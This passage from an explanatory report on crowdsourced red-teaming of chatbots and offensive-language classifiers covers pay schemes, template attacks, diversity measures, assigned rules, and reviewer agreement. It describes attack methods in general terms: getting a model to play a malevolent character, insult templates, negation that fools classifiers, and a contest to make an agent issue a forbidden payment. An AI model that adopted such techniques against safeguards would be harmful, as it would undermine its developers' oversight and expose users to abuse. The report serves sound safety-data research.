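Their results also suggest that failed attempts have value to a requester. The researchers trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on questions that had fooled one of the target models, and another on the same number of questions picked at random from the same workers, successful or not. On ordinary questions, the first copy's answers exactly matched the correct ones 67.9 percent of the time and the second's 72.5 percent. On questions that had fooled the target model, the two were nearly level, at 49.2 and 48.0 percent. Failed attempts were evidently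 useful for training, though a bonus for success pays nothing for them. Whether the same holds for safety data is an open question, but an attack that an assistant handled well is at least an example of the behavior its developers want.

Success pay also makes income uneven. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), freelancers wrote arguments for possible answers to multiple-choice questions. They earned $18 per passage, plus 10 cents for each judge who chose a correct answer they had argued for and 50 cents for each who chose an incorrect one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per passage and ranged from $2.90 to $15.30. The highest bonus was more than five times the lowest, but with the guaranteed $18 included, the highest total was only about 1.6 times the lowest.

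### Paying only for verified successes

A requester can withhold the bonus until other people confirm that the model was wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a passage. Workers tried to write statements that the model would misjudge. Two other people checked each apparent success, with a third to break ties, and the writer earned a bonus only if the checkers agreed with the writer.

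In the first round, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7 percent of examples, but the checkers confirmed real errors in only 18.3 percent of all examples. The figures were 16.6 and 8.1 percent in the second round, and 17.5 and 8.6 percent in the third. About 38 percent of apparent successes failed the check in the first round, and about half failed in each later round. Many of these failures were probably honest, since a writer and a checker can read a subtle statement differently. Even so, if every apparent success had earned a bonus, about half of the bonus money in the later rounds would have gone to examples that failed the check.

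The platform that Kaushik and colleagues adapted for their study includes this requirement in its goal. According to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), its users look for examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not.

Verified errors also get harder to find as the model improves. Nie and colleagues report that workers took an average of 199 seconds per verified error in the first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third, when the researchers added new kinds of text. At those rates, a bonus of $1 per verified error would have earned workers about $18 an hour in the first round, $10 in the second and nearly $13 in the third. The researchers raised payments as the rounds got harder but don't give the amounts.

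From the second round on, the researchers also trained several versions of the model and picked one at random each time a worker submitted a statement. This made it harder to exploit one model's quirks, because a trick that depended on one version's weakness would fail some of the time, though a template that worked on every version would still succeed.

Verification doesn't stop workers from using templates either, because a template attack can be a real success. Suppose one worker writes 10 varied attacks in an hour and another writes 30 from a single template. Four in ten of each worker's attacks succeed, and reviewers confirm every success. The pay rates in this table are set so that the first worker always earns $15.

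| Payment rule | Rate | Pay for 10 varied attacks | Pay for 30 template attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour | $15.00 | $15 | $15.00 |
| Per completed set of five | $7.50 | $15 | $45.00 |
| Per verified success | $3.75 | $15 | $45.00 |
| Per verified success using a new method | $3.75 | $15 | $3.75 |

Only the last rule makes the template a bad deal. But under that rule someone has to decide what counts as new, and a worker who can't see the rest of the dataset may spend an hour on an idea someone else submitted the week before. That seems too risky to base a worker's whole wage on. It seems more reasonable to pay for time and add a modest bonus for verified attacks that use a new method. The researchers could then time a few people at the start of each round and reset the rates.

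Verification also requires paying reviewers, who can rush too. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* describes paying them $2.00 for five questions. The researchers used questions with known answers for about a tenth of the tasks, paid a 50-cent bonus to reviewers who got at least 80 percent of these right, and disqualified those below 60 percent. For ordinary labeling, Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that encourages workers to skip questions they aren't sure about. In preliminary experiments with over 900 pairs of workers and tasks, error rates fell significantly at the same cost or less. Similar experiments could test payment rules for attacks.

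### Making workers compete

Mechanical Turker Descent, the competition that Dinan and colleagues cite, comes closest to a test of payment rules. In *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had 30 workers per round each train a virtual dragon in a text adventure game. Workers wrote commands in plain English, such as an order to put on a crown, along with the game actions the dragon should perform. The researchers trained a separate model for each worker on that worker's examples and the pool from earlier rounds. They published a leaderboard and paid the top workers a bonus.

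A worker couldn't do well just by submitting a lot of easy examples, because the score depended on how the worker's dragon handled everyone else's commands. For worker *i*, it was

*S*ᵢ = (*m* × Σ Acc(*M*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) + *t* × Acc(*M*ᵢ, *T*)) / ((*N* − 1) × *m* + *t*)

The sum runs over the *N* − 1 other workers. Acc(*M*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ) is the accuracy of worker *i*'s model on worker *j*'s examples, *m* is the size of the smallest worker's dataset, and *T* is a shared test set of *t* examples. An easy example does little to improve the worker's own model and gives points to everyone else. An impossibly hard example lowers rivals' scores slightly, but it also goes into the training data of the worker who wrote it. Collusion achieves little because, with 30 workers, a friend's examples count for at most 1/29 (3.4 percent) of the score.

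Yang and colleagues compared this with flat pay per example, keeping total spending equal. The model trained on data from the full competition reached 41.8 percent accuracy, and the one trained on flat-pay data reached 33.4 percent. In a third version, workers competed for the bonus but wrote exactly ten examples and never saw how the current model handled them. The model trained on that data reached 38.6 percent. Its 5.2-point lead over flat pay is the best available estimate of the effect of competition alone. With a simpler type of model, the lead was only 1.0 point.

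Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money. The competitors also had a leaderboard and got their scores by email after each round, and many returned for later rounds. The researchers recruited new people for the flat-pay version and don't report assigning anyone at random. They trained each model ten times, so the reported margins of error cover variation between training runs but not the chance that one group of workers was better at the task.

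The scoring has a more serious drawback for safety data. Yang and colleagues note that competitors had to produce examples resembling one another's, because each model was tested on the other workers' examples. That suits a dragon learning ordinary commands, but in safety work it could push people toward attacks that everyone already knows. A worker who found a new attack would gain little, since it wouldn't help their model with anyone else's examples.

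### Quotas and stopping rules

A quota, the number of items a worker has to deliver, can affect the work as much as the pay rate does. Yang and colleagues had one group write exactly ten examples per round and another write at least ten within 40 minutes. Without the upper limit, workers wrote 30 percent more on average, and accuracy rose from 40.2 to 41.8 percent. These workers were competing for a bonus, whereas workers paid a flat amount per set have no financial reason to write more than ten.

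Quotas can also discourage variety. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes a Dynabench contest in which each team submitted 100 questions to fool a question-answering model, and the team with the highest rate of validated model errors won. Because the number of entries was fixed and only the success rate counted, a failed experiment lowered a team's score, and a team with one reliable trick would have done best by using it for all 100 questions.

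Stopping rules can reward success even without a bonus. In the work by Nie and colleagues, workers finished the job as soon as the model got a statement wrong, or after at most five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. They could finish soonest with an early success, real or mistaken, though the bonus for verified errors gave them a reason to be careful. Google's rules for LaMDA had a similar effect, because participants who reported an unsafe reply early could stop after five exchanges instead of ten. A fixed number of turns for everyone would remove this incentive, but workers would then have to continue conversations that had already turned abusive.

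### Prize contests

Recent public contests have paid only for success. The contest behind *APort Vault*, held from March to August 2026, offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for getting an AI agent to make a forbidden payment at three levels of difficulty, and nobody won the $5,000. Two easier tutorial levels carried no prize.

The organizers therefore paid out at most $1,500. Removing empty submissions and a few containing personal information left 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. That's no more than $1.33 a session, a little less than Ganguli and colleagues' lower rate of $1.50 a conversation. But most people in the contest got nothing, including everyone who made the 853 attacks on the top level. That may be fine for hobbyists, but not for people who need the income. The prizes also didn't keep people coming, since almost 98 percent of the attacks arrived within a week in March.

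Contests can also be gamed in ways that ordinary tasks can't. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) analyzes open contests in which each improvement becomes the new public baseline and anyone can enter under several names. Zanolini and Le applied the published prize schedule of one $20,000 contest to its records for a single track. They found that the winner of one period could have earned $9,600 instead of $6,000 by splitting their entries between two names and taking both first and second prize. They don't claim that anyone did this.

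They also show that a fixed bonus for each accepted improvement rewards people for splitting one improvement into several, much as a template turns one idea into many attacks. Their remedy is to pay for how much progress each entry adds, so that splitting earns nothing extra. This works when a contest has a single exact score, but attacks have none because nobody has agreed how much a new kind of harm is worth compared with a tenth example of an old one.

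Another of their results applies more directly to paid attack work. When the check on each entry is noisy, any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back will also pay something, on average, for useless entries. Their proof assumes a particular kind of random error, but reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly approve one useless attack in ten and the bonus is $1, each useless attack is worth 10 cents on average, and someone who submits 60 of them an hour averages $6 an hour. Zanolini and Le propose a fee per entry large enough to cancel this profit. Charging crowdworkers to work would be indefensible, but a limit on submissions per hour would at least cap the payout.

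### How pay changes what people will do

In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) tested how money affects people's willingness to do harm. They hired crowdworkers through one task to attack another by passing on potentially sensitive information from it. About a third were willing, and that share doubled when the researchers raised the pay.

Red teaming differs because the requester owns the target and has asked for the attack, but the result is still relevant in two ways. Workers in a safety collection see which attacks succeed, and an outsider could pay them to share those attacks. A requester can also use money to push workers past their own limits. Ganguli and colleagues told workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk and paid the same for any topic. If the most disturbing material had earned a bonus, workers who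 needed the money would have had a reason to ignore that advice.

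## Repetition and coverage

Template attacks are the easiest kind of repetition to spot, but a collection can be repetitive even if every worker is honest and writes each attack from scratch. Repetition reduces attack diversity, the range of topics, harms and methods the attacks cover. A filter trained on a thousand versions of one insult may miss most other kinds of abuse.

### Why honest workers repeat themselves

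Workers are asked to find failures, so a worker who finds a subject the assistant handles badly has good reason to return to it. Workers also tend to know about the same harms. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe a system at Google DeepMind that gives workers varied combinations of instructions, and argue that people who choose their own attacks drift toward familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Paying for more attacks is an expensive way to widen coverage, because the extra workers may exploit the same weaknesses.

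A crowd can also be less varied than its size suggests. Of the 324 workers who attacked Anthropic's assistant, 115 answered a demographic survey. None said they were under 25, 82 percent were white, and 92 percent reported no disability. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether people from different groups wrote different attacks.

About 50 workers wrote about 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each, while the others averaged 28. At two sets of five attacks an hour, 620 attacks would take 62 hours. Few people are likely to have 620 different ideas for making a chatbot misbehave.

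An effective number of workers expresses this concentration in one figure. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the attacks that worker *i* wrote, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ²

Ten workers who contribute equally count as ten, and one worker who writes everything counts as one. Suppose the 50 prolific workers split their 80 percent equally and the other 274 split the remaining 20 percent equally. Then

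*N* = 1 / (50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073²) = 1 / 0.01295 ≈ 77

By this measure, the collection is as concentrated as if 77 equally active people had written it. The true figure must be lower, because workers within each group surely differed in output. If ten workers in the group of 50 wrote half of its attacks, the effective number would fall to about 50.

When Ganguli and colleagues compared their target models, their main results held even with a separate baseline for each worker. This supports their ranking of the models, but statistical adjustment cannot make up for attacks that workers never wrote.

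### What a model to beat does to variety

Competing against a live model pushes workers away from the most obvious attacks. In the blind comparison by Dinan and colleagues described earlier, the attacks had less profanity and more negation and figurative language than the plain offensive messages. Milder insults such as "idiot" were also rarer, at 5 percent compared with 12 percent.

The kinds of offense also became more evenly spread. Annotators sorted the same messages into five classes: bullying, sexual content, violent content, content targeting protected groups, and content targeting other groups. Bullying was far less dominant in the attacks than in the plain messages. Applied to the class shares, scaled to add up to 100 percent, the formula for the effective number of workers gives 2.9 effective classes for the plain messages and 4.6 for the attacks, out of a possible five.

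Workers can converge on whatever beats the model. The word "not" appeared in 2.8 percent of all plain messages, 5.8 percent of first-round attacks and 9.8 percent of third-round attacks. Negation was far from dominating the dataset, but if that trend continued for several more rounds, the requester would have a new cluster of similar attacks to worry about.

Retraining the classifier between rounds discourages repetition, because a trick stops working once the classifier has learned it. A chatbot that stays the same throughout a collection doesn't force workers to change tricks. A classifier trained on first-round attacks had an F1 score of 71.8 on other attacks from that round but only 32.1 on attacks from the third. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the data, since a third-round message counted only if it got past a classifier trained on the first two rounds, and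 would probably get past a similar one too. Even so, the result suggests that workers had moved on to new tricks.

### What the crowd missed

Anthropic's dataset contains no requests for malicious code. More than 300 workers made nearly 39,000 attempts, and none of them asked the assistant to play a malevolent character, a method that a few staff had found in informal tests.

Workers most likely overlooked attacks that used code or role-play because they didn't know about them, rather than through lack of effort. The task gave them no indication that the models had been trained on Python code, and someone new to chatbots in 2022 had little reason to expect that assigning one a character would change its behavior. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that sharing the interface with more domain experts might have produced attacks involving code.

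Workers also put much of their effort into familiar harms. The most common topics in a tagged sample were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent misconduct such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics. Requests for advice on committing violence seem to have succeeded more often, by the workers' own ratings, than attempts to draw out offensive language. Workers would probably have spent less time on offensive language if they had chosen topics only by where the assistant was weakest, so habit and familiarity seem to have mattered as well.

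### Measuring diversity

Topic tags are the simplest measure. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and choose up to two of 20 tags. They based the list on published taxonomies, companies' moderation guidelines and the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset. Anyone can understand the resulting counts, but someone has to read the conversations, and this sample was under 3 percent of the collection. Tags also record an attack's subject but not its method, so a template and a subtle trick can both count as "hate speech."

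Researchers can use embeddings to compare every conversation without paying people to read them all. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces from a conversation, and conversations with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then group similar conversations into clusters. Weidinger and colleagues did this with four datasets together, taking up to 4,000 conversations from each. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, divided the resulting map into 20 clusters, and had people label each cluster.

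The four datasets were one from Anthropic, one from an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, the STAR conversations, and a set of real conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's cluster counts.

| Dataset | Largest cluster | Conversations in the three largest clusters | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
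| Ganguli and colleagues | Requests for help with malicious acts | 52% | 8.3 |
| DEF CON | Refusals and questions about AI training | 43% | 10.3 |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Gender and race bias | 56% | 7.4 |
| Real conversations | Advice and recommendations | 55% | 7.3 |

Weidinger and colleagues say in one place that their method produced less clustering than the others, and in another that the clustering was similar. By this calculation, their conversations are slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's and clearly more concentrated than those from DEF CON. This isn't a failure, because they deliberately focused on hate speech and stereotypes. The figures show that the detailed instructions moved workers to the areas the researchers had chosen, but they don't show that detailed instructions give broader coverage than open ones.

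The clusters have limitations too. The researchers chose 20 so that people could inspect them all, and a different number would change the results. Writing style and the target model's behavior can also affect the map. "Refusal," for instance, describes what the model did rather than what the worker tried.

A near-duplicate rate is a narrower measure, the share of attacks worded almost the same as another attack. One way to score the similarity of two sentences is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. Two attacks from the insult template that differ only in group and letter share 10 of 14 distinct words and score 0.71. A request for the same insult in different words could easily score below 0.2, so the measure catches copied sentences but misses repeated ideas.

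This kind of repetition appears in datasets that many researchers reuse. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One said that most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 questions and answers, were rewordings of the same actions. Another found that some of the 500 prompts in AdvBench differed only superficially.

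None of these measures can reveal an attack that nobody tried. To find one, a requester has to compare the collection with an outside source, such as a list of failures that staff already know about or complaints from real users. In the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, two clusters, one for advice and recommendations and the other for image analysis and software, held 44 percent of the real conversations but less than 1 percent of those from the three red-teaming datasets combined. Part of this gap comes from the task, since STAR workers couldn't upload files. The rest suggests that people trying to break a chatbot think of different things than people trying to use one.

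### Topics and plans

The mildest remedy is to give workers a topic to start from, as Dinan and colleagues did half the time. With 1,365 topics and 3,000 single-message attacks, each topic would have been used for about one message, so no topic could dominate that half of the data. However, workers could still reuse the same joke for different topics, such as Gouda cheese and bowling. The paper doesn't compare messages that had a topic with those that didn't, so the effect is unknown. A requester could measure it at almost no cost by assigning topics at random and recording which messages had one.

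In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked workers for a single subject and a written plan for each attack, but they had no comparison group that worked without a plan. Future projects could use software to compare each new plan with the worker's earlier ones and suggest a change of subject if they're too similar. This would catch repetition before the worker spends time on the attack or anyone has to read the result.

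### Assigning a rule to break

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind gave workers a specific goal. The researchers were training Sparrow, a chatbot that answers questions and can look up evidence online, and wrote 23 short rules for it, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A worker saw one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. Each rule made sense on its own, so workers could switch between rules quickly.

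The researchers tested the approach on an earlier version of the chatbot. In 538 conversations, workers tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to get it to say anything harmful, and their instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. Reviewers then checked every conversation against every rule, with two people judging each one.

Reviewers judged that workers assigned a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than workers given the general instruction. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which workers with the general instruction seldom seemed to think of even though it was on their list. Mentioning a neglected harm apparently isn't enough to get people to try it. Requests for malicious code were also missing from Anthropic's dataset. Mentioning such attacks in the instructions might have produced a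 few, but assigning them to some workers would probably have produced more.

Glaese and colleagues also found that rules made the data more useful for training. They trained one classifier to judge conversations rule by rule and another to give a single verdict of safe or unsafe. They scored both by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen unsafe conversation above a safe one. The rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.85 with all the training data and 0.81 with half of it, while the other scored 0.77 with all of it. If that holds elsewhere, a project could train an equally good filter on fewer attacks. But both classifiers learned from the same conversations, in which workers had targeted specific rules, and the two also differed in design. The result therefore supports labeling by rule but does not show whether assigning rules produces better attacks.

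### Combining instructions at random

STAR extends the idea from one rule to a combination of up to five settings, which its developers call parameterized instructions. Software fills in a template with random values for the rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the software also picks a demographic group to target. Workers still choose their own topic but must commit to it before they start. In January 2024, 225 workers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

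The software combined the settings at random, so the researchers could later separate the effect of each one. The target model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about any one race or gender. But combinations of race and gender explained its failures significantly better than race and gender considered separately, and in exploratory tests it did worse on some groups of nonwhite women. If workers had picked their own targets, there might have been too few attacks on each combination for the researchers to notice this pattern.

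However, each extra setting spreads the data more thinly. A project with 20 rules, three levels of pressure and five kinds of use has 300 combinations, so 8,360 conversations would provide about 28 for each. Adding ten demographic groups would leave fewer than three. This limits the detail researchers can expect only if they want to analyze all the settings together. Weidinger and colleagues also stopped at five settings because workers can keep only so much in mind, and they warn that such tight instructions may make it harder for experts to use their expertise.

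The study also tested demographic matching by having members of the targeted group write half of the attacks on that group and outsiders write the other half. The researchers expected members to know the relevant stereotypes better, but found no significant difference in success rate between the two halves. This result doesn't show whether matching makes attacks more varied, because success rate doesn't measure variety.

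Matching made more difference among the reviewers. Those from the targeted group said the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50 percent of their judgments, compared with 41 percent for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The paper also reports a combined rate for outsiders, once as 30 percent and once as 39, but neither is consistent with 41 percent on both rules, so the separate figures are safer to use. On this evidence, a project that can afford only one kind of matching should match the reviewers. That can be difficult, since the researchers couldn't recruit as many people as they wanted from some groups.

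### Limits per worker and suggested drafts

A cap on the number of attacks per worker would reduce concentration directly, but it would also shrink the dataset. If Anthropic had stopped everyone at 250 attacks, and each of the 50 prolific workers had reached that limit, the effective number of workers would have risen from 77 to about 123. The dataset would have shrunk from 38,961 attacks to about 20,300, and replacing the lost attacks would have taken about 660 more workers writing the usual 28 each.

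That calculation leaves out skill. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies, as scored by the preference model. The regression on first HITs suggested that workers who do many tasks also tend to be better from the start, so a cap could remove some of the best attackers along with the repetition. Limiting how many attacks of one kind each worker can submit seems more sensible. Someone who has submitted 20 attacks on the same theme could keep working by switching to another.

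Software can also suggest ideas to workers. In the question-answering study *Models in the Loop*, a language model drafted questions that workers could accept, edit or reject. When workers had no drafts and were not asked to fool a model, 0.63 percent of their questions were valid and fooled the target model. When the software offered the drafts that the target model had handled worst, the rate rose to 4.02 percent, and the time per success fell from more than three hours to about 29 minutes.

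However, these questions weren't especially useful for training. On one set of adversarial questions, a model trained on them scored an F1 of 45.5. A model trained on questions from workers who tried to beat a live model without drafts scored 53.0, even though only 1.86 percent of those questions had fooled their target. Questions written with other versions of the tool were better training data than unassisted questions, by up to 6.1 points. The study measured speed, success and training value but not variety, so its results don't show whether the drafts made workers' questions more alike. That is a risk if everyone gets suggestions from the same model, because that model's patterns would replace the habits of 50 prolific workers.

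The choice of model and method would affect what kind of help workers get. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) tested several ways of having a language model write questions to provoke a chatbot. Some methods produced more varied questions and others more difficult ones. The paper reports that the results compared well on both counts with messages written by Xu's crowdworkers. For drafts, variety seems more useful than difficulty, because a person can improve a weak idea but may not think of an unfamiliar one.

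### Freedom or direction

A list of rules contains only harms that someone has already thought of. In the Sparrow experiment, at least 19 conversations under the general instruction revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or the release of risky information. The paper gives the total number of conversations as 566 in one place and 540 in another, but the rate is about 3.5 percent either way. The frequent use of the tag "Other" in Anthropic's sample also suggests that predefined lists miss some harms.

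When workers are free to choose their own topics, the requester has little control over what they leave out. Anthropic's workers concentrated on malicious requests and the DEF CON participants on passwords and personal data, though according to Weidinger and colleagues neither project had described these as key targets. The Sparrow experiment is the best evidence for directing workers, because it compared assigned rules with a general instruction on the same chatbot.

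A sensible design would assign most of the work and leave some of it open. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a fixed taxonomy with free exploration. If the Sparrow rate held, about 70 of 2,000 open conversations would contain harms missing from the list, and the requester could turn those into new rules. The requester could shrink the open share as fewer new harms turn up. Workers also need to be free to refuse an assigned rule without penalty, so the requester has to count how many attacks each rule received, not how often the software assigned it.

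Twenty of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed described red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts. Several warned that covering many categories means little if the prompts within each one differ by only a few words. One interviewee had fixed 22 categories before collecting anything, which made assessment systematic but could miss unexpected harms. Another had watched how people attacked a chatbot and then sorted the attempts into six types, which could catch such harms but relied more on the researcher's judgment. A third used a language model to cover more topics, and relied on people for subtler and rarer cases.

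Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the findings apply more to public datasets than to what AI companies do privately. Ten reused existing datasets, so their work had the same gaps as those datasets. One considered a dataset representative because it included every category in a published taxonomy. None had worked on red teaming with specialists from outside computer science, although one said that judging answers about poison gas requires professional knowledge.

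## Checking what workers submit

When a worker submits a harmless message as offensive, an offensive-language classifier will usually mark it as safe, and the software will record a successful attack. The entry looks exactly like one from a real attack, even though the classifier was right. Adversarial data needs more checking than ordinary data because collecting it means picking out the cases where a person and a model disagree, and those include most of the person's mistakes.

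### False successes

Suppose workers submit 1,000 messages as offensive, but 50 are harmless. In an ordinary dataset, 5 percent of those labels would be wrong. Now suppose the workers are trying to fool a classifier that errs on 5 percent of both offensive and harmless messages. It will miss about 48 of the 950 offensive messages, which are real successes. It will also correctly pass about 48 of the 50 harmless ones, so about half of the apparent successes are false.

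A better classifier makes the proportion worse. With an error rate of 2 percent, there are 19 real successes and 49 false ones, so about 72 percent are false. If *m* is the share of submissions with a wrong label and *e* is the classifier's error rate, the false share of the apparent successes is

*m*(1 − *e*) / (*m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*e*)

This equals one half when *m* and *e* are equal. If a classifier makes fewer mistakes than the workers, most of its apparent failures are the workers' mistakes.

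The early target models were much weaker than that, but the problem grew as they improved. In the collection by Dinan and colleagues, 74.3 percent of messages got past the target model in the first round and 18.3 percent in the third. If 5 percent of submissions had been harmless and all of them had passed, they would have made up about 7 percent of the successes in the first round and 27 percent in the third. The paper doesn't report whether anyone checked each attack.

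Trained people make such mistakes too. In the first round run by Vidgen and colleagues, each entry went to one other annotator for checking, and these annotators marked 1,011 as incorrect. Experts then threw out 385 of those, about 3 percent of all entries, and corrected the label or wording of the other 626.

Checking is most useful on the apparent successes. In the example with a 5 percent error rate, these 95 messages contain about 48 of the 50 wrong labels, and the other 905 contain two or three. Having three reviewers read only the apparent successes takes 285 judgments, compared with 3,000 for the whole set. Vidgen and colleagues divided the work similarly from the second round on, with three to five people checking each original entry that had fooled the model and one person checking each perturbation.

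### Training and automatic filters

Good training leaves reviewers fewer wrong labels to catch. Two experts in online hate supervised Vidgen's annotators, and the team updated the guidelines after each round as the annotators asked for more detail. The researchers also paid for training time and meetings, which few requesters could afford for hundreds of platform workers. Requesters can instead use a short qualifying test with known answers, which costs less.

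By talking to annotators, Vidgen and colleagues also found a problem unrelated to wrong labels. In the second round, some annotators were submitting template attacks, which repeated a sentence and changed only the identity being insulted. They said they wanted to cover many identities and to fool the model as often as possible. The researchers banned templates because a classifier easily learns to recognize many copies of one sentence. These annotators earned £16 an hour however much they wrote, so pay per task can't be the only cause of template attacks.

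Before a reviewer sees anything, software can remove empty submissions and exact duplicates, group near-copies, and hold back sets that someone finished implausibly fast. It can also compare each perturbation's label with the label it was supposed to reverse. Vidgen and colleagues discovered only after completing their paper that 18 perturbations had the same label as the original entry, which this simple comparison would have caught.

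Off-task text is harder to filter. Deleting whatever a toxicity classifier labels harmless could remove the most valuable entries, because a successful attack on a classifier is, by definition, offensive text that it labels harmless. It's safer to look for signs unrelated to offensiveness, such as a message that ignores the assigned topic or repeats the instructions.

Automatic scores can't replace human review either. Ganguli and colleagues had their preference model score each of the assistant's replies given the conversation so far, and used the lowest score to measure how badly the assistant had behaved. Lower scores generally but not always went with higher success ratings from the workers. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the preference model was trained on the workers' own choices between replies.

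The two measures also gave different results on one of the study's main questions, whether larger models are harder to attack. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The preference model's scores indicated that one type of assistant got harder to attack as it grew. But that type had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in this case to get high scores from the preference model. Independent reviewers could have helped settle the question, but they rated attacks only on the largest models.

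### Independent review and adjudication

The three main collections used human reviewers differently. Xu and colleagues had workers label replies on a four-level scale of how many people would find them unsafe, then had three other workers verify the labels.

On that scale, a failure rate depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. In a test on 180 adversarial conversations, reviewers thought that 45 percent of the replies from BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, would bother at least some people, but only 12.2 percent would bother most people. For GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, the figures were 40.6 and 16.7 percent. GPT-2 therefore looks safer than BlenderBot at the first threshold but less safe at the second. With so few conversations, either gap could be due to chance. Still, readers can learn little from a verified failure rate unless the researcher also reports the threshold.

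Vidgen and colleagues added adjudication, in which an expert makes the final decision on a disputed entry. Annotators checking an entry could mark it as correct or incorrect, or flag it as unrealistic or as having the wrong type or target of hate. An original entry went to an expert if at least two annotators objected, while a perturbation went if one did. Over the four rounds, experts reviewed 3,719 entries, about 9 percent of the total. This has experts review the entries most likely to need them, but they can't correct mistakes that all the annotators missed, because they see only disputed entries.

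Ganguli and colleagues relied on workers' ratings of their own attacks during collection and brought in reviewers afterwards. They randomly sampled 500 attacks on each of two models, and three reviewers rated each conversation using the same question and scale as the original worker. This let the researchers estimate how reliable the workers' ratings were, but the rest of the dataset has only the worker's rating and the automatic score. Checking during collection also lets a requester correct a misunderstanding before a worker repeats it, or pay bonuses only for verified successes.

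### How much reviewers agreed

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this when several people rate each item:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of ratings for the same item that match, averaged over all items. *P*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, found by squaring the overall proportion of each label and adding the squares. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

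Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle items with different numbers of ratings, and it can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. For yes-or-no labels in a large dataset where every item has the same number of ratings, alpha and kappa are almost identical.

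| Collection | What people judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Types of offensive language in a message | Alpha | 0.41 |
| Xu and colleagues | Offensive or safe | Alpha | 0.53 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, round 2 | Whether an original entry's labels were right | Alpha | 0.815 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, round 3 | The same | Alpha | 0.55 |
| Vidgen and colleagues, round 4 | The same | Alpha | 0.52 |
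| Ganguli and colleagues | Attack success from 0 to 4, rated by the worker and three reviewers | Kappa | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success or failure, same four people | Kappa | 0.49 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Success or failure, three reviewers only | Kappa | 0.55 |

The figures from Xu and colleagues come from a separate task in which workers identified types of offensive language, so these figures don't directly measure agreement on the four-level scale.

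Suppose 35 percent of the ratings in the sample counted as successes, as in the workers' own ratings of the whole collection. Two people would then agree by chance about 55 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 would mean that they actually agreed about 77 percent of the time, and a kappa of 0.55 about 80 percent.

The lowest figure, 0.32, understates how closely the raters agreed, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. Agreement rose when the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything lower as failure, and rose again when they left out the worker who had written the attack. The second increase suggests that attackers judged their own work a little differently from outsiders, though the statistic doesn't show whether they were more generous.

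Researchers describe these numbers differently. Vidgen and colleagues call 0.55 and 0.52 moderate, while Ganguli and colleagues describe results that reach 0.55 as "poor to fair." Comparisons are also risky when the mix of labels differs. Two reviewers who agree on 90 percent of items have a kappa of 0.8 if half of the labels are positive, but slightly below zero if 95 percent are.

Part of the drop after Vidgen's second round probably reflects harder material. Animosity, the researchers' term for implicit or subtle abuse, rose from 15 percent of hateful entries in the second round to 24 percent in the third and 29 percent in the fourth. People tend to disagree about it more than about open abuse. Animosity also fooled the target models 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for threats, so annotators who look for whatever fools the model can end up with the material that people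 find hardest to label.

### What extra reviewers add

Suppose each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

So three reviewers raise accuracy from 80 to about 90 percent, and five raise it to about 94 percent. This table applies the same assumption to the 1,000 messages from the earlier example.

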